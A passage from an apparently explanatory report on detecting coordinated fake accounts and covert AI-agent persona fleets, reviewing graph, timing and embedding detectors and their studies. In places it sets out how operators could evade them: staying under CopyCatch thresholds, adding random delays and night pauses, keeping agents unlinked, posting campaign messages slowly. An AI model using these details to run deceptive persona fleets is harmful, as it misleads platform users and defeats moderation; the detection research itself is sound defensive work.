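CoReRank, another method in Dutta's thesis, ranks accounts and tweets together. It assumes that credible people retweet good tweets, and that a tweet is good if credible people retweet it. Each account therefore gets a credibility score and each tweet a merit score, and the algorithm uses each set of scores to update the other. Without its extra terms, the calculation is:

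merit of a tweet = 0.6 × Σ (credibility of retweeter × link weight) ÷ (0.6 + number of retweeters)

credibility of an account = 0.6 × Σ (merit of tweet × link weight) ÷ (0.6 + number of tweets retweeted)

The link weight is 0.5 for a retweet and 0.75 for a quote, in which the user adds a comment. If three accounts, each with a credibility of 0.9, retweet a tweet, its merit is 0.6 × 1.35/3.6, or 0.225. If each account's credibility is 0.2, the merit is 0.05. The next step uses the tweet's merit to help determine the credibility of everyone who retweeted it. The algorithm repeats both steps until the scores stop changing.

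The full version starts with a credibility score for each account. It lowers this score if the intervals between the account's retweets are unusual, and raises it if the retweets are about similar topics. Members of an exchange often retweet one post after another within a minute, on whatever topics the list includes.

Dutta tested CoReRank on 10,451 accounts, including accounts that had retweeted posts from two exchanges and accounts that verified users followed. Precision at the top of its ranking of collusive accounts averaged 0.82, compared with 0.22 for the best competing method that needed no labels. CoReRank+, a version that also used some labels, had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.70 for the 2018 classifier.

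CoReRank may well perform worse elsewhere. Annotators labelled most of the accounts by hand, with instructions to look for aggressive retweeting and check the time between retweets. CoReRank also uses the time between retweets, so it may have partly reproduced the annotators' rule.

The way Dutta collected the data also split the graph almost in two. Of the 2,667 accounts that verified users followed, only ten had retweeted anything from the exchanges, which probably made the group easy to recognise as genuine. But the annotators also classed 2,719 people who had retweeted posts from the exchanges as genuine, so this split can't explain the whole result.

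A fleet could exploit CoReRank's assumptions. Marta, the invented nurse who bakes, posts about a few related topics at a human pace, so she would start with high credibility. If 200 such personas repost an advertisement for a blender, the advertisement gains merit, which makes the personas look more credible.

CoReRank+ can help if the platform already knows some members of the fleet. It gives known collusive accounts a large negative score, which lowers the merit of what they retweeted and then the credibility of others who retweeted the same things. An AI company's list of banned accounts could help identify the first members, but genuine fans of a promoted product would also lose credibility if they retweeted the same posts.

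### Graph neural networks and AI-driven bots

A graph neural network also passes information along links, but it learns from labelled accounts how much each kind of link should count. The model starts with a list of numbers that describes each account, based for example on its profile and posts. In each layer, it combines an account's numbers with those of its neighbours:

new description of an account = σ(W₀ × own description + Σ Wᵣ × average description of neighbours by link type r)

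The link types might be "follows" and "is followed by". Training sets the tables of weights W₀ and Wᵣ. The simple function σ lets the network learn more than weighted sums. After two layers, an account's description includes information about its neighbours' neighbours. A final step turns the description into a probability that the account is a bot.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the description is a single suspicion score and the model gives equal weight to the account and its neighbours. An account with a score of 0.2 whose neighbours average 0.8 would move to 0.5. Averaging works well if bots mostly link to other bots, but less well for fake accounts like those in Cyabra's analysis. Those accounts interact more with real users than with each other, so their neighbours' average score will look human.

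Researchers have built many detectors of this type for Twitter. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which detects bots that use language models, cites BotRGCN and several others. Most benchmarks for training these detectors consist of real Twitter accounts from before language-model bots were common, so it is unclear how useful the learned weights still are.

*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) tested this directly. It trained detectors on TwiBot-22, a collection of labelled Twitter accounts, and applied them to accounts from four simulations in which language models ran the bots: OASIS, BotSim, EvoBot and the paper's own GraphMind. The OASIS simulation ran 1,000 agents for 50 rounds.

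A detector can fail such a test for reasons that have little to do with language models. Links in a simulation may form differently from links on Twitter, so a model trained on one may perform poorly on the other. The test can also be too easy, because the OASIS data contained only bots and the researchers had to add 1,000 human accounts. A detector might then distinguish accounts by where they came from rather than by who ran them.

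Even if these detectors identified every bot correctly, a platform that allows labelled AI accounts would still need to know which ones secretly work together.

### Which graph signals should work on fleets

Links between accounts look more promising than shared targets. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reports that the accounts in the fox8 botnet followed each other densely. Yang and Menczer found these accounts through AI refusal messages the accounts had posted, so the density is probably not just a result of the search method.

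The simulation by Orlando and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When the ten campaigners knew their teammates, they had about eight links per agent, out of a possible nine. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* provides a rough comparison. It analysed 19 retweet networks from real information operations, which also included many ordinary users, and found between 1.1 and 3.3 links per account after filtering out weak links. A team as tightly connected as the simulated one should stand out in such networks, but an operator who keeps the agents from linking to one another would remove the signal.

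Shared targets remain useful if an operator rents the same personas to many clients, or buys followers for the personas from an engagement seller. In the second case, the dense block would contain the seller's accounts and customers, and only a few of those customers would be the operator's personas. Finding the block would show that the personas' followers were bought, but not that one operator ran the personas.

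When accounts have too few posts in common to reveal a connection, rare items that they share can help. The French network that Anthropic described had about 70 websites of its own, and accounts that kept linking to them would be easy to connect. Accounts that praise a well-known blender, each in its own words, have no rare item in common.

The closest parallel to an agent fleet within paid engagement may be the core users of an exchange, the fake accounts that the service controls. *Weakening the Inner Strength* looked for them on a YouTube exchange using only the graph of who commented on whose videos. It repeatedly removed accounts with weak connections until only a tightly linked core remained. The method's developers considered it impractical because it needs a complete record of the interactions between collusive users, and built a second detector that uses only the accounts' timelines.

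Missing data would cause the same problem with a fleet. An outside researcher who sees a random tenth of a fleet's accounts will see only about 1% of the links within the fleet, because both ends of a link have to be in the sample. The platform has all the links, so it can use graph methods that would fail for almost anyone else.

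## Detection from timing

Shared taste can explain why 20 accounts like the same five pages. It is a weaker explanation if all 20 also like each page in the same week, because people usually come across a page at different times. Timing-based detectors add the time of each action to the engagement graph. Some look for synchrony between accounts, and others look for an unusual rhythm within a single account.

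### CopyCatch and lockstep likes

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector that Facebook was using to find fake likes on pages. It looks for a group of at least n accounts that all liked the same m or more pages, with the group's likes on any one page falling within the same time window. Each page has its own window, so accounts that liked a shoe shop together in January and a blender company together in March would still count. A looser version lets each account miss some of the pages.

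Checking every possible group would take too long, so CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen likes and grows a group around each one:

1. It takes the page and time of one like and finds other accounts that liked the page at about the same time.
2. It looks for other pages that many of these accounts also liked at about the same time as each other, and adds them until the group has m pages.
3. It moves each page's window to the average time of the group's likes and keeps the accounts that fall within enough of the windows.
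4. It repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds or until the group stops changing.

Facebook kept its real thresholds secret, but Beutel and colleagues use 20 accounts, five pages and one week as an example. Suppose a seller with 1,000 accounts has 100 customers, and fills each order as far as it can without creating such a group. It could deliver all 1,000 likes to four customers, but only 19 to each of the other 96:

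4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 likes, instead of 100,000.

After that, each page could gain fewer than 20 likes a week, or about three a day. This calculation assumes that CopyCatch finds every group that breaks the rule and that the seller fills orders one after another. A seller that divided its accounts among customers more cleverly could deliver more. How much more depends on the answer to a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which was still unsolved in general when Beutel and colleagues wrote.

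Slow delivery alone doesn't evade a rule like this. The BoostLikes farm spread 621 likes over about two weeks, which is still far more than three a day. At the example thresholds, CopyCatch could have found the farm's accounts if at least 20 of them had also served the same four other customers at a similar pace.

The method depends on sellers reusing their accounts. Beutel and colleagues argue that attackers have to use the same few accounts for many pages because Facebook's other defences make accounts hard to obtain. An agent fleet with a single client may not need to reuse its accounts this way. In the invented fleet of 200 agents, each agent reposted only two of the ten posts, so none could belong to a group with five shared targets, even if they all acted in the same minute.

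### SynchroTrap and matched actions

SynchroTrap, a system that Cao, Yang and colleagues published in 2014, compares accounts two at a time. Two actions match if they have the same target and happen within a set time of each other, such as one hour.

| Page | Account A liked it at | Account B liked it at | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | 10:05 | Yes |
| 2 | 10:30 | 10:40 | Yes |
| 3 | 11:00 | 14:00 | No |
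| 4 | 15:00 | – | No |
| 5 | – | 16:00 | No |

The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions, with each match counted as one action. A and B made eight likes in total, with two matching pairs, which leaves six distinct actions and a similarity of 2/6, or 0.33. If the times were ignored, the similarity would be 0.6, because the accounts have three of their five pages in common.

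SynchroTrap then links accounts that are similar enough and groups the connected accounts. The members of a group don't all need to have liked the same pages. If account A matches B on some pages and B matches C on others, all three can end up in the same group.

This makes the method more flexible than CopyCatch, but it still needs fairly active accounts. If two accounts each made two reposts and one pair matched, their similarity would be 1/3, the same as for A and B. But that score would rest on a single match, which two fans who saw the same popular post that morning could easily produce.

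### HawkesEye and retweets that lead to more retweets

HawkesEye, another detector in Dutta's thesis, looks at one account at a time. It uses a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Someone who has just retweeted a post is probably still looking at their phone, so another retweet may soon follow. The model describes this with a rate that changes over time:

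λ(t) = μ + α × Σ e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The rate λ(t) is the expected number of retweets per unit of time at time t. The base rate μ applies when the account has not retweeted recently. The sum covers the account's earlier retweets, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the rate by α at first, and ω sets how fast the effect fades.

Suppose an account retweets at 12:00, 12:10 and 12:20. Time is in minutes, μ is 0.02, α is 0.05 and ω is 0.1. The middle columns show how much of each retweet's effect remains.

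| Time | 12:00 retweet | 12:10 retweet | 12:20 retweet | Sum | Expected retweets per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 12:20 | 0.135 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 1.503 | 5.7 |
| 12:30 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.368 | 0.553 | 2.9 |
| 13:00 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 1.3 |

At 12:30, for example, the rate is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.553 = 0.048 per minute, or 2.9 per hour. By 13:00 it has almost returned to the base rate of 1.2 per hour.

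HawkesEye finds the μ and α that best fit each account's retweets. It combines them with a summary of the topics the account retweets about, then gives the account the label of the most similar account in the training data.

The data came from the "Delete Facebook" campaign of March 2018. Three annotators labelled 2,508 people who had retweeted posts with its hashtags, and classed 507 as fake and 2,001 as genuine. On a version of this data with equal numbers of fake and genuine users, HawkesEye reached a precision of 0.964 and a recall of 0.960. Judging by the improvements Dutta reports, the best competing scores were about 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall.

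These scores are weaker evidence about paid engagement than they seem. Dutta collected the accounts through hashtags rather than from a blackmarket service. The annotators classed an account as fake if it retweeted spam, promoted irrelevant content, had a fabricated profile, or made many tweets or retweets within a few seconds. The labels therefore depend partly on timing and text, which HawkesEye also uses.

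It is also unclear how much the timing contributed. HawkesEye rescales each account's history so that the first retweet is at 0 and the last at 1, and it fixes ω at 0.1. On this scale, the first retweet still has 90% of its effect when the last one happens. With so little decay, α mainly reflects whether the account sped up over the whole period, rather than whether it retweeted in short bursts. An account that made 20 retweets in ten minutes would look the same as one that spread them over nine days with the same relative spacing.

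Balanced data also makes the detector look more precise than it would be in practice. If the scores refer to the fake accounts, HawkesEye wrongly flagged about 3.6% of genuine ones. If only one in 100 retweeters were fake, precision would fall to about 21% at the same error rate.

### How exchanges weakened synchrony

Paid engagement had already made synchrony a less reliable signal before AI agents appeared. A premium seller that controls its own accounts can still produce an obvious burst, as AuthenticLikes did when it delivered more than 700 likes within four hours. But members of a credit-based exchange decide when to log in, so their likes may not arrive together.

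Suppose one member spends 20 minutes on Tuesday evening retweeting 30 posts from the exchange's list, and another retweets the same 30 posts on Saturday. An engagement graph would link the two accounts strongly, but SynchroTrap with a one-hour limit would find no matches between them.

Dutta makes a similar objection to NDSync, an earlier detector that assumes genuine retweeting varies more than fraudulent retweeting. Blackmarket users retweet from different accounts at different times, so their activity is neither fully synchronised nor periodic. NDSync also needs the complete list of retweets, which outside researchers often can't get.

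The exchange does leave a trace within each account. Both members made 30 retweets about 40 seconds apart, which few people do when reading for pleasure. CoReRank, which ranks accounts and tweets together, uses such intervals for this reason. But some genuine accounts also retweet at short intervals. Dutta found that several news agencies looked like fake retweeters because their employees retweet the agencies' stories over and over.

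### What an agent's schedule can reveal

A fleet's operator needs software to decide when each agent acts. If the software goes through the accounts one after another, their actions will follow each other at short, similar intervals.

A likely example of a covert agent fleet appeared in February 2026 on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined four accounts that had posted 131,399 comments, almost a third of the comments in the initial data. Nearly all of those with a usable timestamp were posted on a single day. Comments from at least two of the accounts appeared on 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between them.

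Comparing the text would probably not have exposed these accounts, because their comments were unusually varied. The average similarity between two comments by the same account was 0.157, compared with 0.258 for other accounts on the platform. Li attributes the timing to a script run by one person, but accepts that several operators could also explain the varied text.

Fast comments are common on Moltbook, so a 12-second gap is weaker evidence there than on Facebook. *Agents in the Wild* found that the median first comment came 16 seconds after the post, although the four accounts may have written many of those comments themselves. The huge volume on one day is harder to explain by chance.

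An operator can hide this pattern by adding random delays, which weaken both synchrony and regularity. But delays also make a fleet less effective if it needs to react to news or keep up a conversation. In the simulation by He and colleagues, agents that posted only every eighth round had almost no influence.

Random delays also don't hide shared outages. If one computer runs all 200 personas, a power cut would silence them at the same moment. A single outage might be a coincidence, but supposedly unrelated accounts that repeatedly disappear and return together would be suspicious.

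The time of day when an account is active can also be informative. *Agents in the Wild* found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours, and attributed this to the agents' human owners. If Marta, the invented nurse, supposedly lives in Ohio but is active only during office hours in Tel Aviv, her schedule may be a better clue to her operator than her profile is.

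Dutta's classifiers measure the spread over the day with entropy:

entropy = −Σ pₕ log pₕ

Here pₕ is the share of an account's posts that fall in hour h. An account that posts only between noon and one o'clock scores 0, while one that posts equally in all 24 hours scores log 24, or about 3.18. A persona that posts around the clock would have an unusually high score, but an operator can schedule it to stop posting for several hours each night.

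### Bursts of engagement on Moltbook

Moltbook is a large public record of when AI agents act. Mukherjee and colleagues collected 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments by 11,874 agents over 30 days. They call a burst of activity by at least five agents within ten minutes a coordination episode, and merge overlapping episodes.

The 5,479 episodes around posts involved 8.8 agents on average and lasted about four minutes. Mukherjee and colleagues also report 13 episodes around comments, averaging 4.15 agents, which is impossible under their minimum of five.

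Many of the episodes may be ordinary activity. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million Moltbook posts over 40 days for *Form Without Function*. Among posts that received comments, the median time to the first was 55 seconds. If many agents check the feed and reply to whatever is new, five unconnected agents can easily reply to the same post within ten minutes.

#### Labels based on spam

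Mukherjee and colleagues had no list of agents known to be coordinated, so they labelled a post or comment as suspicious if Moltbook had marked it as spam and enough agents had engaged with it in a short time. They then gave a positive label to each agent that repeatedly took part in such bursts of engagement.

They call these labels weak because the platform's moderation can miss spam or flag harmless posts, and no human checked the results. An agent without a positive label isn't necessarily innocent. The labels also already include timing, so a synchrony detector tested on them would get credit for matching the rule that produced them.

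Mukherjee and colleagues present a dataset and some measurements, but they leave training and comparing models to later work and don't report the accuracy of any detector. The Moltbook data are therefore evidence that bursts are common among these agents, but not that a detector can identify which bursts share an operator.

#### The 506% difference

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared each post that had coordinated engagement with others from the same community and about the same time, matching them on factors such as how active the author was. Over the first five days, the posts with coordinated engagement received 506% more comments and upvotes, or about six times as many.

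Part of this difference follows from the definition of a coordinated post, which requires at least five participating agents. The comparison, as described, includes the engagement from the episode itself. If the average comparison post had received two comments or upvotes, the average coordinated post would have received about 12, of which roughly nine could have come from the episode. Only the remaining three would show that other agents had paid it more attention.

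The platform's own accounts also affected the result. Mukherjee and colleagues linked 2,328 agents to the creator of Moltbook, who they say used many of them for maintenance and testing. Excluding this system-linked activity reduced the difference from 506% to 365% and the number of coordinated posts from 5,479 to 2,375, so more than half of the apparent coordination involved the platform itself.

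The paper also reports that coordinated posts appeared 243% more often in feeds, but the numbers behind this are hard to reconcile. The dataset records 3,100 sightings of posts in 31 feed snapshots, yet 87% of coordinated posts reportedly appeared in at least one snapshot. That would be about 4,780 different posts, more than the total number of sightings.

#### Changing the thresholds

Stricter definitions of an episode don't usually give lower counts, though we would expect them to if the episodes were a stable feature of the data.

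| Minimum number of agents | Window | Episodes around posts | Extra early engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 minutes | 7,485 | 487% |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 5,010 | 436% |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 3,040 | 413% |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 5,479 | 506% |
| 7 | 5 minutes | 3,211 | 402% |
| 7 | 10 minutes | 2,058 | 352% |

With a five-minute window, the count rises slightly when the minimum number of agents goes from five to seven, even though any burst with seven agents also has at least five. Doubling the window increases the count when the minimum is five, but reduces it when the minimum is three or seven.

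Merging may explain some of this, because a longer window can combine several short episodes into one. But episodes last only four minutes on average, so there should not be many long ones to combine or split. Coordinated posts get more engagement under all six settings, but the default setting gives the largest difference, so the exact percentage is not very reliable.

### Pairs of agents with the same hours

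*Agents in the Wild* compared agents in pairs, a little like SynchroTrap, but ignored what they were responding to. It divided time into ten-minute windows and calculated:

similarity = windows in which both agents were active ÷ windows in which at least one was active

The timing analysis found 160 pairs with a similarity above 0.5. The most similar pair, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, were both active in 61 of 64 windows, a similarity of 0.953.

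These pairs can include at most 320 agents, or 1.2% of the 27,270 in the study. Most of the 13.7% of agents with at least one sign of coordination were therefore flagged for copied text, similar names or replying to themselves.

The study includes no estimate of how many pairs would match by chance. With 27,270 agents there are about 372 million possible pairs, so if each pair had a one-in-a-million chance of matching by coincidence, about 372 would match. Many agents posted too rarely to match anyone, which lowers the expected number, but two agents with the same default schedule could match without sharing an owner. Sixty-one shared windows are hard to attribute to chance, but the threshold also admits pairs that were active together in only two windows out of three, which could much more easily happen by chance.

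### Regular posting as a sign of automation

Li tried to answer a different question, namely which agents posted on their own and which did so because a person told them to. Agents on Moltbook typically run on a "heartbeat", a timer that makes them check the platform at regular intervals. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, while a person's interventions would disturb the rhythm. The test uses the coefficient of variation:

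coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has an average gap of four hours and a coefficient of variation of about 0.2. Another agent, with gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 6 minutes and 15.6 hours, has the same average but a coefficient of about 1.7.

Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Of 55,932 agents, 9,838 had posted at least five times, which was enough for the test. In this group, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by humans, with the rest in between.

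The thresholds are doubtful, because an agent can post irregularly without any human help. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the default heartbeat as 30 minutes, while Li describes a minimum of four hours. Suppose an agent checks Moltbook every 30 minutes and has a one in eight chance of posting each time. It will post every four hours on average, but the gaps between posts will have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − 1/8), or 0.94. For the coefficient to fall below 0.5, the agent's chance of posting at each check would have to be greater than three in four.

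Zerhoudi and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing, with a coefficient above 0.7. Yet these agents were plainly automated. More than a quarter of the gaps between their actions were shorter than a second, and one agent had performed 58,995 actions. They worked in rapid bursts separated by pauses, which produces a high coefficient.

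The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments in this analysis, while Li used only posts and ignored gaps under a second. Still, irregular timing is poor evidence that a human is in control. A covert operator who added random delays would also make the agents look more human by this test.

#### The shutdown

Li had no agents known to be autonomous or human-prompted, so Li used a natural experiment as the main check on the method. A security breach forced Moltbook offline at the end of January 2026, and when it returned on 3 February, all agents needed new login credentials. If the method worked, the agents it classed as autonomous should have come back at different times from those it classed as human-prompted.

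Li gives two contradictory accounts of who returned first after the shutdown. In one, human-influenced agents returned first, and 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. In the other, autonomous agents resumed "before human operators re-engaged" and made up 47.9% of the active authors between 3 and 6 February. Li presents both results as support for the method. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, because Li puts it at 44 hours but the start and end times in the same paper are about 68 hours apart.

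#### Agents with similar names

Li also looked for agents that someone might have registered in a batch, such as MoltBot_1, MoltBot_2 and MoltBot_3. Li removed numbers and common endings such as "bot" or "ai" from the agents' names, then grouped agents when at least three had the same remaining name. These groups contained 6,823 of 22,020 agents, or 31%.

A name like "coalition_node", which 167 agents shared, probably indicates a single source. But another of the largest groups was 125 agents whose names reduced to "Gpt", which unrelated people could easily choose. Batch names were also only weakly related to posting regularity, in no consistent direction. That isn't surprising, since the names may show who created the agents, while regularity is supposed to show whether a person is prompting them now.

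### Why open agents are an imperfect stand-in

Accounts on Moltbook don't have to pass as people. An agent there can reply within seconds, post all night and call itself number 47 in a series without looking out of place. A covert agent on Facebook has good reason to avoid all three. Detectors that work on Moltbook may therefore depend on traces that a careful operator would remove.

In another respect, Moltbook may be the harder setting, because its agents regularly download the same instructions from the platform and so can change their behaviour together even if they have different owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that daily posts halved after Moltbook redesigned these instructions in March 2026. Ordinary users on a platform for humans don't download shared instructions like these, so a fleet that acted in bursts might stand out more clearly there.

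Shared ownership is also less informative on Moltbook than elsewhere. Li cites security researchers who found that roughly 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Two agents may share an owner for innocent reasons, since running several is a normal way to use the platform. The breach also showed that people could post directly as any agent, so some posts may not come from AI.

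Covert personas also need to last longer. In a 40-day study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 92.7% of the Moltbook agents with at least five actions had stopped by the end. An operator who wants readers to trust Marta has to keep her active for months. That gives investigators more timestamps, but it also gives the operator more time to notice which habits get accounts suspended.

The lack of reliable labels is the most serious problem for all four Moltbook studies. None had data showing which agents shared an operator, so none could measure how many fleets a timing signal would miss or how many unconnected agents it would wrongly flag. Researchers who plant a campaign themselves can measure both.

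## Detection from similar meaning, tested on planted campaigns

An operator can ask a language model to write one message in 200 different ways, so a fleet's posts may make the same point without sharing a sentence. Some detectors look for this similarity in meaning. Researchers have tested these detectors on campaigns they planted themselves, where they know exactly which accounts belong to the campaign.

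### Copies and rewordings

The simplest text detectors look for copies. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* compared posts by their trigrams, or sequences of three characters ("blend" contains "ble", "len" and "end"). Two posts counted as duplicates if more than 80% of their combined trigrams appeared in both. This rule catches a copy with a word or two changed but misses a paraphrase, so the paper calls its count of coordinated accounts a lower bound. The count is a lower bound only if the rule missed more coordinated accounts than it flagged by mistake.

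Real campaigns already use AI to reword their posts. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) analyses 3,634 automated accounts that left pro-Russian comments on Telegram, many of them in channels for occupied parts of Ukraine. About a third of the roughly 317,000 comments they left in those channels were unique. During Moldova's 2025 election, 95% of the comments from Russian bots were unique, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site.

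The comments varied much less in meaning than in wording. Under a post about rain in a Moldovan city, bots left more than a dozen comments claiming that President Maia Sandu had ruined the country's weather. In the Ukrainian case, DFRLab sorted the comments into 69 recurring themes. Posting times would have been little help in detecting the bots, because they looked much like those of real users.

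DFRLab found many of the accounts because they posted unusually often or repeated identical comments. Accounts that reworded everything and posted less would have been easier to miss, so AI rewording may be more common than this sample suggests.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The model that produces it has learned to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example.

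| Sentence | Embedding |
|---|---|
| My new blender crushes ice in seconds. | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Ice cubes don't stand a chance against this mixer. | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 |

The only word in both sentences is "ice", so a search for copied text would not connect them. Cosine similarity, which Pacheco and colleagues used to compare lists of reposts, also works on embeddings:

similarity = (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.949 × 0.943) ≈ 0.98

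The two numbers after the division sign are the lengths of the embeddings. A sentence about a quiet night shift might have the embedding 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, and its similarity to the first sentence would be only 0.31. A detector treats two posts as a match if their similarity is above a cut-off, such as 0.85.

Some models give similar embeddings to a sentence and its translation. Richard, Giordani and colleagues (2023) used this in *Unmasking information manipulation* to build a single system for finding copied, reworded and translated posts. The system measures how far apart two messages are in meaning, spelling and language. A reworded post should be close to the original in meaning but not in spelling, while a translation should also differ in language. They tested the system on text from ChatGPT and the translation program DeepL.

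### From matching posts to a suspicious channel

Matching posts are common even without a campaign, because many people write about the same news. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, therefore considered how much of two channels' output matched. A Telegram channel is a feed that its owner broadcasts to subscribers. For each pair of channels, they calculated the strength of the tie between them:

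w = c ÷ √(n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, one from each channel, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

Suppose two channels each publish 98 posts in a week and 28 pairs match. The tie is 28/98, or 0.29, and a channel with five such ties scores 1.43. If two news channels each publish 1,000 posts and 50 pairs match, the tie is only 0.05, even though more pairs match. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis first tried the method without dividing by the number of posts, large news channels ranked above the campaign.

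### Campaigns planted among real channels

The real data came from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts from March to August 2025. Antonakaki and Ioannidis added invented channels to this dataset but posted nothing on Telegram. A campaign usually had ten channels. Each had the description and writing style of a real channel. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day about current headlines for each channel, plus one or four posts with the campaign's message.

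The messages were fictional. Some made claims about invented organisations, for example that a relief group had diverted aid convoys. Others were vague rumours that contained no distinctive name, for example that a new humanitarian corridor would soon open.

Depending on which of the 20 campaign designs was used, the channels copied a message, paraphrased it, wrote half the versions in Russian, or restated it in each channel's own voice. They published within five minutes of each other or over six hours. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also varied the number of channels, added links to some campaigns, and placed some in the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, when real channels were busiest. They generated each campaign three times and averaged the results.

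They tried five detectors on every campaign:

- The identical-text detector looked for the same text on two channels within an hour.
- The link detector looked for the same web address within an hour.
- The synchrony detector looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity would predict.
- The wording detector looked for posts with many of the same words and word pairs within six hours.
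- The meaning detector looked for posts with an embedding similarity of at least 0.85 within six hours.

The table gives the AUC of each detector for 11 of the 20 designs. The campaigns had ten channels and four campaign posts a day, except where noted in the table.

| Campaign | Identical text | Links | Synchrony | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
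| Copied, over six hours | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| – with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| – with five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| – during the war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| – with a vague rumour | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
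| – with a vague rumour, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| English and Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Own voice, vague rumour, over six hours, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first three detectors each worked on one kind of campaign and failed on the rest. Identical-text matching scored perfectly on copied posts but only 0.36 to 0.53 once the channels reworded them. Synchrony detection scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, but only 0.42 to 0.54 when they posted over six hours. A score below 0.5 means the campaign looked less suspicious than the average real channel, probably because real news channels sometimes copy each other or post at the same time when news breaks.

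The wording detector caught many paraphrases but performed poorly when the campaign was small or its message contained no unusual names. In a five-channel campaign, each channel can be tied to only four others in the campaign, so at least one of its five strongest ties must be to a channel outside it.

The meaning detector reached an AUC of 1.00 in all 18 designs with four campaign posts a day. Writing half the posts in Russian made no difference. In every ten-channel design with four posts a day, at least 87% of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign.

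### Slower campaigns

The other two designs had one campaign post a day, and the meaning detector's AUC fell to 0.94 for paraphrased posts and 0.87 for posts in each channel's own voice. Even with these scores, an investigator who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, one campaign channel in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

The number of real channels explains the difference. At an AUC of 0.94, about 6% of real channels rank above the typical campaign channel. With 195 real channels, that is about 12, enough to fill the top ten. At an AUC of 0.87, about 25 real channels rank above it.

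Slower posting was the cause, because the same kinds of vague rumour were easy to detect at four posts a day. The formula for the score suggests why. Suppose each campaign post matches its counterpart on every other campaign channel, and nothing else matches. If each channel also makes ten ordinary posts a day, cutting campaign posts from four a day to one lowers each tie from 4/14 to 1/11 and the score from 1.43 to 0.45.

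Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured the same score for 100 real channels over one week with no campaign present. The median was 0.14, and a tenth of the channels scored 0.44 or more. A campaign channel scoring 1.43 would stand out among them, but one scoring 0.45 would be hard to tell from the tenth of real channels that resemble each other most.

In the slowest own-voice campaign, embeddings did no better than word matching, with an AUC of 0.87 for both. Failed rewrites may have helped word matching a little. In the own-voice campaigns, 3% to 6% of the campaign posts were exact duplicates because the researchers used the original text when the language model failed to restate the message.

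The ordinary posts may also have made the campaigns easier to find. The same language model wrote them for all the campaign channels in response to the same day's headlines, so some probably matched across channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that these posts may be less varied than real ones. The posts can't explain the whole result, since the slow campaigns had just as many of them and were much harder to detect. But they could explain part of the remaining AUC of 0.87 to 0.94. Planting channels with no campaign message would show how much.

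### Which real channels looked coordinated

To measure false positives, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's cut-off so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels. With four campaign posts a day, the meaning detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels, or less than one channel on average. For the slow own-voice campaign, it wrongly flagged 16.6% of real channels, or about 32, and correctly flagged eight campaign channels, for a precision of roughly 20%.

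An investigator of a real campaign could not choose the cut-off this way, because doing so requires knowing who the members are. A cut-off that suits a loud campaign would miss most of a slow one, and the investigator would not know in advance which kind to expect.

The errors also fell unevenly across political groups. In the slow own-voice campaign, the meaning detector flagged 30% of the channels labelled "alternative geopolitics", 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute this to channels that relay the same news agencies or echo each other's statements. A platform that acted on these flags alone would therefore silence some political communities far more than others.

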